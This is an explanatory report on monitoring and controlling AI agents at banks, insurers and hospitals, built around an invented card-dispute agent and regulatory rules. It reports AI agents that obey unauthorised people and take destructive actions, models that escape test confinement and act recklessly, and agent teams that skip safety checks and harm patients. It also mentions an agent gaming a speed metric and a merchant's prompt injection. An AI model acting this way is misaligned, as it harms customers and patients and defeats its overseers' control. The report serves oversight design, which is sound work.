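# Real-time monitoring and control of AI agents in regulated industries

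## What AI agents do and what regulated firms answer for

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by sending requests to other systems. It can look up an account, change a record or pay out money. Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms are starting to use agents, and they remain legally answerable for the results. Real-time monitoring means examining an agent's behaviour while it runs, soon enough to change what happens. Control means preventing, limiting or stopping an action. How much of either a firm needs is an open question, because both cost money and slow the work down, and much of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo.

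Banks have been quick to use AI in operations and risk management but more cautious about core financial decisions, according to a June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare orders.

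### From an answer to an action

Most people know language models as chatbots. A person types a question and gets text back in a single exchange, called a turn, and the text has no effect until somebody acts on it. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an insurer that uses a language model to help its claims staff with incoming claims. The vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model arrives at its output, and the insurer worries about hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. So the insurer gives the model its own documents to draw on, has qualified staff check the output before anyone uses it, and sends none of it directly to customers. Staff spend some time dealing with the false statements they catch, and a false statement can affect a claim only if they miss it.

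The same draft describes a financial institution that gives an agent a short, well-defined set of operational tasks. A language model generates the steps, and because its output is probabilistic, the agent may repeat a task, do tasks in the wrong order or go outside its assigned range. There is no adjuster between the agent and the firm's systems, so an error affects them directly. The institution therefore bars the agent from financial transactions until it has tested the agent further, and staff review a sample of the agent's work.

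A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it supplies a goal, a list of available tools and a description of the information each tool needs. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call (for example, the name of the refund tool, an account number and an amount), the program passes the request to the relevant system and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer, and the loop runs until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps. A trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs on one task. Because the model can reach the firm's systems only through this program, the firm can intercept a tool call before any other system carries it out.

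Some agents propose actions but do not carry them out. One large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies runs an agent that continuously looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to catch them. The agent plans and calls tools for hours on end, but its output is a proposal, much like the insurer's draft text, because the bank's fraud team approves every rule before the bank applies it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, compared with the same months a year earlier, although that comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes.

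### The dispute agent

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented to help show what changes when no person is present. A card issuer uses an AI agent to handle disputes, which are customers' complaints about charges they do not recognise or goods that never arrived.

| The dispute agent (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Running time | 20 hours a day |
| Cases | 2,000 a day (100 an hour) |
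| Tool calls | 12 a case (24,000 a day) |
| Refunds | half of all cases, averaging $80 |
| Largest refund without a person's approval | $500 |

On an average day, then, the agent makes 1,000 refunds worth $80,000 in total, and it makes a tool call every three seconds.

Suppose a cardholder writes that she does not recognise an $80 charge from an online shop. The agent's first eight calls gather information. It opens the case file, then retrieves her account, the transaction, the merchant's details, her earlier disputes, the merchant's delivery evidence, a fraud score from another of the issuer's programs, and the issuer's policy on disputes. These calls change nothing, but they bring her personal data into the model's input. The ninth call either posts an $80 refund or marks the dispute as declined. The agent then writes its reasons into the file, sends her the decision and closes the case.

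Each step builds on the ones before it. If the sixth call returns delivery evidence for another customer's parcel, the ninth may post a wrong refund, the tenth will record a false reason for it and the eleventh will send a misleading letter. Each of these calls would look normal on its own.

Real guidance has included limits like the $500 one. The Financial Stability Board's June draft included human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above set thresholds, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In the final version, published in October, the board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). But a size limit catches only large refunds, so no employee sees the typical $80 case before the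 money is sent.

### What a regulated firm answers for

A regulated firm needs a licence to operate and can lose it. A supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve for many American banks, can send in examiners, demand documents and require changes. The firm also owes its customers specific duties. A card issuer, for example, must investigate a disputed charge within a legal deadline. The firm must also produce records of what it did and why. A hospital is in much the same position, since it is inspected, owes its patients care and confidentiality, and keeps a chart for each of them.

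None of these obligations falls on the software. An agent cannot hold a licence or answer an examiner's questions under a duty to be truthful. If the dispute agent declines a refund that the customer is legally entitled to, the card issuer is responsible for the refusal and has to correct it. The Financial Stability Board notes in its draft that a firm which adopts all the recommended practices still has to meet its local legal obligations. Firms and individuals also keep ultimate accountability when machines do most of the monitoring, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

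The June draft suggested that firms might adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because banks have long limited what a junior clerk may approve, and the dispute agent's $500 limit is similar. In its response, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some practices would resemble controls on employees but advised against the label. It wanted firms to concentrate on what they need to be able to find out, including which person, program or other agent had invoked, approved, configured or supervised the agent. The board dropped the idea from the final guidance and told firms instead to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans", as The Express Tribune reported. That seems right, since a manager can ask a clerk what she was thinking, retrain her or dismiss her, and knowing this affects how she works. For an agent, the issuer has the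 trace, the configuration and the names of the people who approved it, and it must be able to produce these when a refund turns out to be wrong.

Banks have an established discipline for software they rely on, called model risk management, in which they validate, approve and review models such as the formula that scores a loan applicant. The current US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly published in April to replace guidance from 2011. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. Experts independent enough to challenge the developers examine whether the design is sound and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors the model's performance as often as the model and its importance require, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if it deteriorates. A bank that urgently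 needs a model may use it before validation is complete, and might then limit its use or monitor it more closely. Supervisors do not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to settle the controls through its own governance. If the invented card issuer were a large American bank, the guidance would probably cover the fraud score that the agent retrieves in its seventh call, provided that the score comes from a conventional statistical model. It would not cover the agent that uses the score to decide on a refund. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model also fits the agent poorly, because it describes something that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a refund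 is a payment. Periodic reviews, too, suit an estimate that drifts over months better than a system that makes 24,000 calls a day.

### Monitoring, control and oversight

Regulators, vendors and researchers use these three words loosely, sometimes interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish two of them, control and oversight. They started from research on company boards, where Cullen and Brennan (2017) had found the same confusion, and adopted an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In their account, control is part of day-to-day operations and happens before or during an action, whether a machine or a person exercises it. Oversight happens after the action or at the level of policy and governance.

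For the dispute agent, a refund system that will not pay out more than $500 without a supervisor's approval is a control. A compliance officer who reads fifty closed cases every Friday and the risk committee that set the limit at $500 rather than $1,000 both exercise oversight. Monitoring means examining what the agent does, and it provides information for both control and oversight. Monitoring alone does not change what the agent does, so an alert prevents no harm if the person who receives it cannot stop the agent.

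Monitoring and control are hard to separate when a person watches a running system and steps in. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, and say oversight can prevent a failure only if the person has a control to use. In their example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line could count as oversight of the line or as one control within a larger system. They leave that choice to management, so long as the firm states clearly how it supervises the system. For an agent, it is simplest to classify each action by its function. If an analyst reads an alert and halts the dispute agent, the reading is monitoring and the halt is control, however the firm is organised.

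Their more useful point is that control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge on the spot. The $500 limit is easy to define because it is a number, and a program can enforce it every time. The actual purpose of the job is to refund the customers who are in the right, and nobody can write a rule for that that covers every case. For those decisions, the issuer depends on the model's output, or on a person with enough time and understanding to disagree with it. Manheim and Homewood warn that control fails when harm arrives faster than the control or the person can react, and that adequate supervision may not exist for some systems. They are more hopeful about systems that are limited and well understood. The dispute agent is only partly such a system, because its dozen or so tools are limited but the language model that chooses among them is not well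 understood. Their paper reviews concepts and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show which controls work on such an agent or how well.

### What "real time" means

A firm that buys "real-time monitoring" could be getting any of three things.

In the strictest sense, "real time" means before an action takes effect. The program around the model holds the refund request while a check runs, and if the request fails, no money moves. This delays every call that the issuer chooses to hold.

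More loosely, "real time" means within seconds of the action. The refund has already gone through, but the issuer can still stop later actions. If the dispute agent makes one call every three seconds, an alert that halts it after half a minute lets about ten more calls through, slightly fewer than it makes in one case. Such an alert is a good defence against a fault that repeats in every case, though it does little about a single bad refund.

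The loosest meaning is within the same working day. Someone reviews the day's traces in the evening, by which time the agent may have made most of its 1,000 refunds. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the issuer can still undo. Manheim and Homewood observe that banks catch some fraud as it happens and some only afterwards, but in time to reverse the transaction. Likewise, the issuer may be able to reverse a mistaken credit that is still on the customer's account, but it cannot undo the disclosure if a letter has given her details to a stranger.

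An agent's task contains many separate acts, so these meanings do not exactly match before, during and after. A check on the ninth call happens during the dispute case but before the refund. If the agent works on one case at a time, it sends the letter about six seconds after the refund, so an alert four seconds after the refund is too late to stop the payment but in time to stop the letter.

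## Why checks at intervals are too slow for some agents

Periodic reviews work for credit models, which mostly fail slowly and only produce estimates for someone else to use. An agent can fail in ways a credit model cannot, and it can spend money as it fails. How long a firm can safely wait between checks depends on the kind of failure and how much the agent can do in the meantime.

### How agents go wrong

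The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake. Suppose each of the hypothetical dispute agent's 12 calls per case is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and never corrected, the agent gets all 12 right in 89% of cases (0.99¹²), which leaves about 227 flawed cases among the 2,000 it handles in a day. If each call is right only 95% of the time, just 54% of cases have no errors.

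Both assumptions are rough. Mistakes often cluster, and the agent's 240 wrong calls a day would spoil only 20 cases if every call in those cases were wrong. Agents also recover from some errors, for instance by retrying a lookup after an error message. An agent that corrects half of its mistakes finishes 94% of its cases with no uncorrected mistakes. A firm therefore can't rely on a vendor's single-step accuracy figure for the failure rate of finished cases and has to measure that rate on its own work.

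A result can also look fine even though the agent reached it by means that the firm would never have approved. If the issuer judged the dispute agent by how quickly it closed cases, the agent could score well by declining every awkward claim. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs could arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. The simulation does not show how often this happens in live markets. In lending, US rules require the reasons in a refusal letter to describe the factors that the lender actually considered, as Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), so a justified refusal that gives the wrong reasons is still a breach.

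Agents that process documents from strangers are exposed to prompt injection, meaning text in a document that the model treats as an instruction. A dishonest merchant, for example, could add a line to its delivery evidence telling the dispute agent to decline the claim. Guda and his co-authors had deployed agents that checked the identities of new customers for a consumer credit product, a task that banks call "know your customer". The model received only the extracted fields it needed, never the raw documents, but they still regard a crafted value in one of those fields as a possible route for injection. This is a judgement about one design, not a measured rate of attack. Injection is a problem for periodic review because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it in every new case, so the number of bad decisions can go from none to hundreds within a day.

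Permissions cause trouble in combination. The dispute agent needs to read customers' details and send letters, so it can send one customer's details to another. A dozen tools make 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, and a reviewer who approves the tools one at a time considers none of these combinations. In the identity-checking deployment, the firm's access system had no procedure for fitting a machine's credentials to one agent's job, so the agents ran on general service accounts with far more access than any single task needed. Access reviews later found permissions that no role could justify. Combining models can also be dangerous. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Jones and colleagues showing that attackers can use two models, each safe by itself, to carry out harmful tasks that neither completes reliably alone.

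In their own experiments, agents work together and leave the checking to one another. They asked a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases costs more than $1,000 a patient on average, so the experiment measured which target the agents sacrificed. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a program that a single agent built with the same model.

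To find out why, the researchers had another language model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos agents did each of these less often than a single agent. Across all five models in the study, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of an average gap of 24 points. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap in either task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification. All the models came from Anthropic and the agents wrote software, so a card issuer can't infer much from the size of the gap. The issuer should be more concerned about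 the mechanism, because a periodic review of each agent separately could miss the problem if every agent is doing its assigned job.

The same experiments show that changing the model can change the results even when the set-up stays the same. On the sepsis task, the gap between team and single agent was about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on that task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. A firm could therefore test its agents thoroughly, change the model and find that the old results no longer apply. The researchers deliberately switched between named models, but a vendor can also alter the model behind a service that the firm already uses, and may do so between the firm's quarterly reviews.

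Many firms would struggle to spot such a change themselves. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms class as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. In the same survey, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网财经.

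### The price of finding out late

For failures that repeat from case to case, a multiplication gives the cost of delay:

Worst-case loss = cases per hour × share wrong × cost of each × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

Suppose the dispute agent handles 100 cases an hour, and a fault makes it wrongly pay an $80 refund in 30 of them. The issuer would lose $2,400 an hour.

| How the issuer checks (invented example) | Operating hours until the agent stops | Wrong refunds | Loss |
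|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly review | 600 | 18,000 | $1.44 million |
| Daily review | 20 | 600 | $48,000 |
| Detection and stopping within half an hour | 0.5 | 15 | $1,200 |

These are worst cases, in which the fault starts just after a review. A fault that starts at a random time runs for half the interval on average, which still comes to $720,000 under a monthly review.

An hour's delay in stopping an agent costs the issuer as much as an hour's delay in detecting the problem. If an alert goes off within a minute but the issuer then takes three hours to find someone authorized to halt the agent, it loses over $7,200, and a faster alert would save almost nothing.

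The issuer also has less choice over the time to detect than the formula suggests. The fault in the example raises refunds from 50 an hour to 80. The hourly count usually varies by only about five by chance, so a simple program that counts refunds would expose the fault within the hour. If the fault affected only one case in 100, it would cost $80 an hour and add 20 refunds to a daily total that typically varies by about 22. The count would not clearly reveal the fault for weeks, and after a month the issuer would have lost $48,000, as much as the large fault costs in a day.

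Checking the count every minute would not help with that. Reading cases would help, but slowly. A compliance officer who reads 50 random cases each week has roughly a 40% chance of finding one of the wrong refunds. This simple kind of real-time monitoring protects against large, sudden faults, but the issuer still needs its slow reviews for the small ones.

### Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a large, sudden fault in a regulated firm predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the morning's events.

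Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached that server. It began sending out small orders and did not stop, because it had no working count of what it had already bought or sold. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks as a result.

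From about 8 a.m. one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying the router and the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alarm, lagged when trading was heavy and could not cut off the router. Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect it. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

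Somebody at Knight therefore noticed trouble almost at once, and the firm spent most of the 45 minutes understanding and stopping it, while losing about $10 million a minute. The incident also shows a weakness in counting losses by the case. Knight had only 212 bad cases, but each could produce any number of trades, and the average loss was over $2 million a case. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The equivalent for the dispute agent would be a check that each dispute leads to no more than one refund.

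Knight is an imperfect precedent. Its router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, while the dispute agent makes one call every three seconds, so a person has far more time to react to most agents than Knight's engineers had. The fault was also an ordinary installation mistake, which the SEC thought a second technician's check could have prevented. Knight lacked both good discipline before the market opened and good monitoring afterwards. It arguably needed the discipline more, but the automatic stop would have worked whatever the cause of the fault.

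### Harm that no alert can catch

The formula works only if a firm can tolerate a few bad actions while it detects the problem. A firm can tolerate a few wrong $80 refunds, but not a letter that gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, or a hospital agent that changes a drug dose just before a nurse gives the injection. When a single bad action is intolerable, even an alert one second later is too late. The firm has to check such actions before they take effect or deny the agent permission to take them.

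Losses can also accelerate over time. Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned that agents at different institutions could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash if they respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A firm could not estimate the resulting losses by multiplying its own number of cases by its cost per case, and halting the agents at one firm would not prevent them.

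### Failures on record

Regulated firms seldom publish accounts of how their agents fail, so the identity-checking deployment is an unusually useful example. It resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas staff had taken several days. But the agents applied an outdated policy that was still in their document store, so they demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit found the mistake, but adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, did not.

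This failure counts somewhat against the case for real-time monitoring. The agents were consistently following a document that looked approved, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would probably not have flagged them. The audit found the error because somebody compared the policy the agents were using with the one actually in force. An automatic comparison could have found it sooner, but only if the firm had built one. The firm could also put the harm right, since extra paperwork annoys customers but does not take money from their accounts.

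According to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues (2026) attacked autonomous agents in a live laboratory for several weeks and documented agents that obeyed people who had no authority over them and took destructive actions on their systems. AI laboratories also had accidents in 2026, when models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real companies' systems during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An agent that handles card disputes lacks the tools those models had, but the incidents show that an agent's confinement can fail, which matters to any firm that relies on confinement without monitoring whether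 it holds.

### The case that firms do not need it

Much of this concerns agents that regulated firms barely use. The usual evidence is a figure of 2% for fully autonomous AI in UK finance, which now comes from two surveys that measure different things. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 2% of *uses* of AI made decisions with full autonomy. It covered AI of every kind, and only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which today's agents run. The two regulators' 2026 survey, published in October, found that 2% of *firms* had agents with broad autonomy, or about two of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions.

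| What UK firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have agents of any kind | 80% |
| Use agents to support people's decisions | 80% |
| Have agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes, or plan to within a year | 9% at most |

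Large firms elsewhere are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, 凤凰网财经 reports. Banks that launch agents, such as BNY and Capital One, keep people involved "at every turn", according to Evident's *Why agentic is so hard*. If a person approves every action that matters, losses between reviews can come only from actions that person approved, so a second system to watch the agent adds cost for little benefit.

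There is also reason to doubt claims of wide adoption. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. But EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites a survey, commissioned by the vendor SoundHound AI, in which only 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, a Capgemini executive estimated that "less than 10% or so" of firms have critical work in production with AI.

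These surveys were conducted at different times and asked different questions, but loose definitions probably also explain part of the spread in their results. Amazon's cloud business warns of "agent washing", the practice of selling basic automation as agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS and Microsoft Present Agentic AI's Banking Business Case*. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 53% of the firms surveyed spent under $100,000 a year on AI and still reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Alexander and Xiao's *An agentic bank?* (2026) advises skepticism about adoption claims because the industry lacks a clear definition and a way to measure the return.

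The sceptics' best argument is that restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage from its faults. If the dispute agent could only draft decisions for staff, its faults would cost nothing until somebody approved a faulty draft. Even a modest limit helps, such as a cap of 60 refunds an hour in the refund system. The fault that causes 30 bad refunds an hour would then add only about ten refunds to the normal hourly total, and the extra cost would fall from $2,400 an hour to $800. The cap works even if no monitor detects the fault, but it delays some legitimate refunds in busy hours.

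That argument succeeds against much of what vendors sell as real-time monitoring. It is weaker against real-time control, because a cap on refunds is itself a control that operates while the agent runs. The 2% figure is also too narrow, because it leaves out agents like the dispute agent, which would not count as broadly autonomous since it pays refunds under a fixed rule, the $500 limit. 46% of firms have some agents that act within predefined rules like this. A rule can limit the size of each action and still allow thousands of wrong ones. However, at most 9% of firms use or plan to use agents for anything like refunds, so most of the 46% presumably let their agents act on less sensitive matters. Only about half of the firms reported any ongoing monitoring. The firms reported all these figures themselves, and the regulators present them as evidence about the participating firms, not the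 whole industry.

Regulators expect the exposure to grow. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, named the ability to do things "at pace" as the main source of new risk. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, though it states that nobody knows how far this will go. This forecast justifies designing agents so that a firm can add controls later, but it is a poor reason to buy them now for an agent that only drafts text.

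### Where the argument holds

A firm can rearrange the loss formula to work out how long it can leave an agent unwatched, dividing the loss it could accept by the loss per hour. If the card issuer could accept a loss of $10,000, the fault in the example could run for a little over four hours. A daily review would be too slow, but the issuer would not need an alert within seconds.

That calculation relies on a guess about the fault, however, and a careful issuer would base it on what the agent's permissions allow. The dispute agent can refund up to $500 without approval and handles 100 cases an hour, so if each case leads to only one refund, it could pay out at most $50,000 an hour. At that rate, it would pay out the same $10,000 in 12 minutes. Lowering the limit from $500 to $100 would extend that to an hour, but staff would have to approve more cases. Sceptics and advocates of monitoring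 are therefore arguing about the same quantity, the time the issuer has to act, since every permission it removes gives it more time.

Checks at intervals are therefore too slow for agents that can act without a person's approval and can lose more between reviews than the firm could bear or recover. The dispute agent meets both conditions, but an agent that drafts fraud rules for a team to approve does not, and neither does one that makes a few reversible changes a day, however sophisticated its model. Fast detection does not help with an action that the firm cannot tolerate even once. The dispute agent's actions differ in this respect, since its eight lookups change nothing, each refund does limited damage, and its letters can disclose information that the issuer can never take back.

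## What supervisors and laws ask for

A firm can calculate from its potential losses how quickly it ought to notice a misbehaving agent. The law may require it to notice sooner, or to monitor an agent whose faults would cost very little. In finance, the clearest legal time limit for alerts applies to securities trading, and it predates the use of language models in trading systems by years.

Laws, supervisory guidance and international advice differ in how much they constrain a firm. A firm that breaks a law can be fined or lose its licence. Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice or what its examiners should look at, and firms may depart from it if they can defend their own approach. Examiners enforce advice from international bodies only if a national supervisor adopts it.

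### Binding rules for trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Its parent directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The definition does not depend on the technology, so it would cover an AI agent that placed orders itself, but probably not one that only drafted orders for a trader to decide on.

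A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading throughout the hours in which it sends orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must watch it, and so must a risk control function that does not report to that trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no deadline. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $800,000 every five seconds. A compliant alert would have reached its staff within the first five seconds, but they spent most of the 45-minute incident deciding what to switch off. The regulation also requires a firm to test its emergency contacts, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

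The same regulation allows far more time for detecting market manipulation. A firm's surveillance system must produce those alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process includes manual work. The longer deadline makes sense because manipulation often shows up only as a pattern across many orders, whereas a runaway algorithm does its damage at once. A firm with AI agents could likewise set different deadlines for different kinds of failure, since a single "real time" standard would be too slow for some and needlessly expensive for others.

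Automatic controls must also block prices outside set bounds, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages before they leave the firm. Another control, called a throttle, counts how often a strategy has run and disables the trading system after a preset number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The dispute agent's equivalent would be a refund tool that switches off after 60 refunds in an hour. Staff may send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

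The regulation also requires "kill functionality", meaning that the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. To cancel orders selectively, it has to know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each one. Even this rule, the strictest in the field, gives a firm no way to reverse trades its software has already made.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates European supervisors, returned to these controls in a briefing on algorithmic trading, published on 26 February 2026 according to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026). The briefing treats hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, as mandatory. It strongly recommends adding soft blocks, which warn the trader before the order goes out, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA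 also considers it best practice to apply the same controls to orders placed by hand.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, focuses on checks before an order is sent. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) states that the controls must also stop any order that has not met the legal requirements for sending it, and that surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The rule therefore requires real-time control, but it sets no deadline for alerts and does not require anyone to watch a screen.

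Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the SEC's first case under it. More than a decade later, brokers still make basic mistakes. The *Market Access Rule* section of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, describes firms that let an exchange set the financial limits on their orders without their input. Others kept no record of their annual review or did not check completed trades for possible manipulation. A supervisor can enforce a binding rule, but a firm can have all the required controls on paper and still set them badly.

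### Binding rules outside trading

The dispute agent places no orders, so none of this applies to it. The law that matters most to an American card issuer is Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit. After receiving a valid written dispute, the issuer has 30 days to acknowledge it and two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve it. The issuer can reject a claim that goods never arrived only after it has investigated reasonably and found that the merchant delivered them as agreed. If the agent declines a claim after reading the delivery evidence for someone else's parcel, the issuer has a legal problem even if its monitoring is good.

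Regulation Z does not specify how the issuer should monitor the software it uses to investigate. An evening review could catch the mistaken refusal weeks before the deadline. The regulation gives the issuer no reason to hurry to catch a wrong refund, because the customer has lost nothing. Much consumer protection law similarly sets a required result and a deadline, and lets the firm choose how to meet them.

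In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes a broader duty. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and payment firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect unusual activity in their computer systems, with alert thresholds and automatic alerts for the staff who respond to incidents. DORA does not single out AI or define "promptly". A European card issuer would probably have to notice if its dispute agent suddenly began making ten times as many calls. But the duty does not cover an $80 refund to the wrong customer, because it looks like any other refund in the computer system.

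The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to monitor AI in use, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. These include judging a person's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. AI in many medical devices falls under the same duties through a separate provision.

Some of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts its own name on it. The provider must build the system so that it records events automatically. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, which includes being able to override its output and to stop it safely. Other duties fall on the deployer, the firm that uses the system:

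- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- suspend its use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it appears to present a risk
- keep the logs under the firm's control for at least six months

A bank that builds its own credit agent takes on both sets of duties. Neither set includes a time limit like the five seconds in trading. The provider's instructions might call for constant human monitoring or a weekly check, and a deployer that followed either instruction would meet this part of the Act. For banks and some other financial firms, the Act treats the deployer's monitoring duty as met if the firm complies with the governance rules in financial services law. Outside trading, those rules mostly let the firm decide how fast its monitoring should be.

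The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and insurance, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A firm designing a credit agent now would still be wise to build in the logs and a way to stop the agent, because adding them to a finished system usually costs more.

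The dispute agent would probably stay outside the high-risk class even after those dates. Card disputes are not on the list, and the entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. But if the issuer gave the same agent a tool for raising customers' credit limits, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, and the high-risk duties would very likely apply. The issuer therefore needs to repeat its legal analysis whenever it adds a tool, even if the model stays the same.

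### Health care

HIPAA, the US federal law on health information, was written for other technology, but it also applies when hospitals use AI agents. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. They must review those records "regularly", but the rule lets them choose how often. If an agent reads patient charts overnight, the hospital must log that activity but can decide whether to review the log that night.

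HIPAA also requires a unique identifier for each user, so that a hospital can trace who opened a record. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, but its drafters did not have in mind software that chooses which records to open. If several agents share one general account, as they did in the identity-checking deployment that Guda et al. described, the log will show that a record was opened but not which agent opened it or for what task. A hospital would find it hard to argue that such a log lets it examine activity properly. Another part of HIPAA limits most uses of patient data to the minimum necessary, which in practice means restricting what the agent can open.

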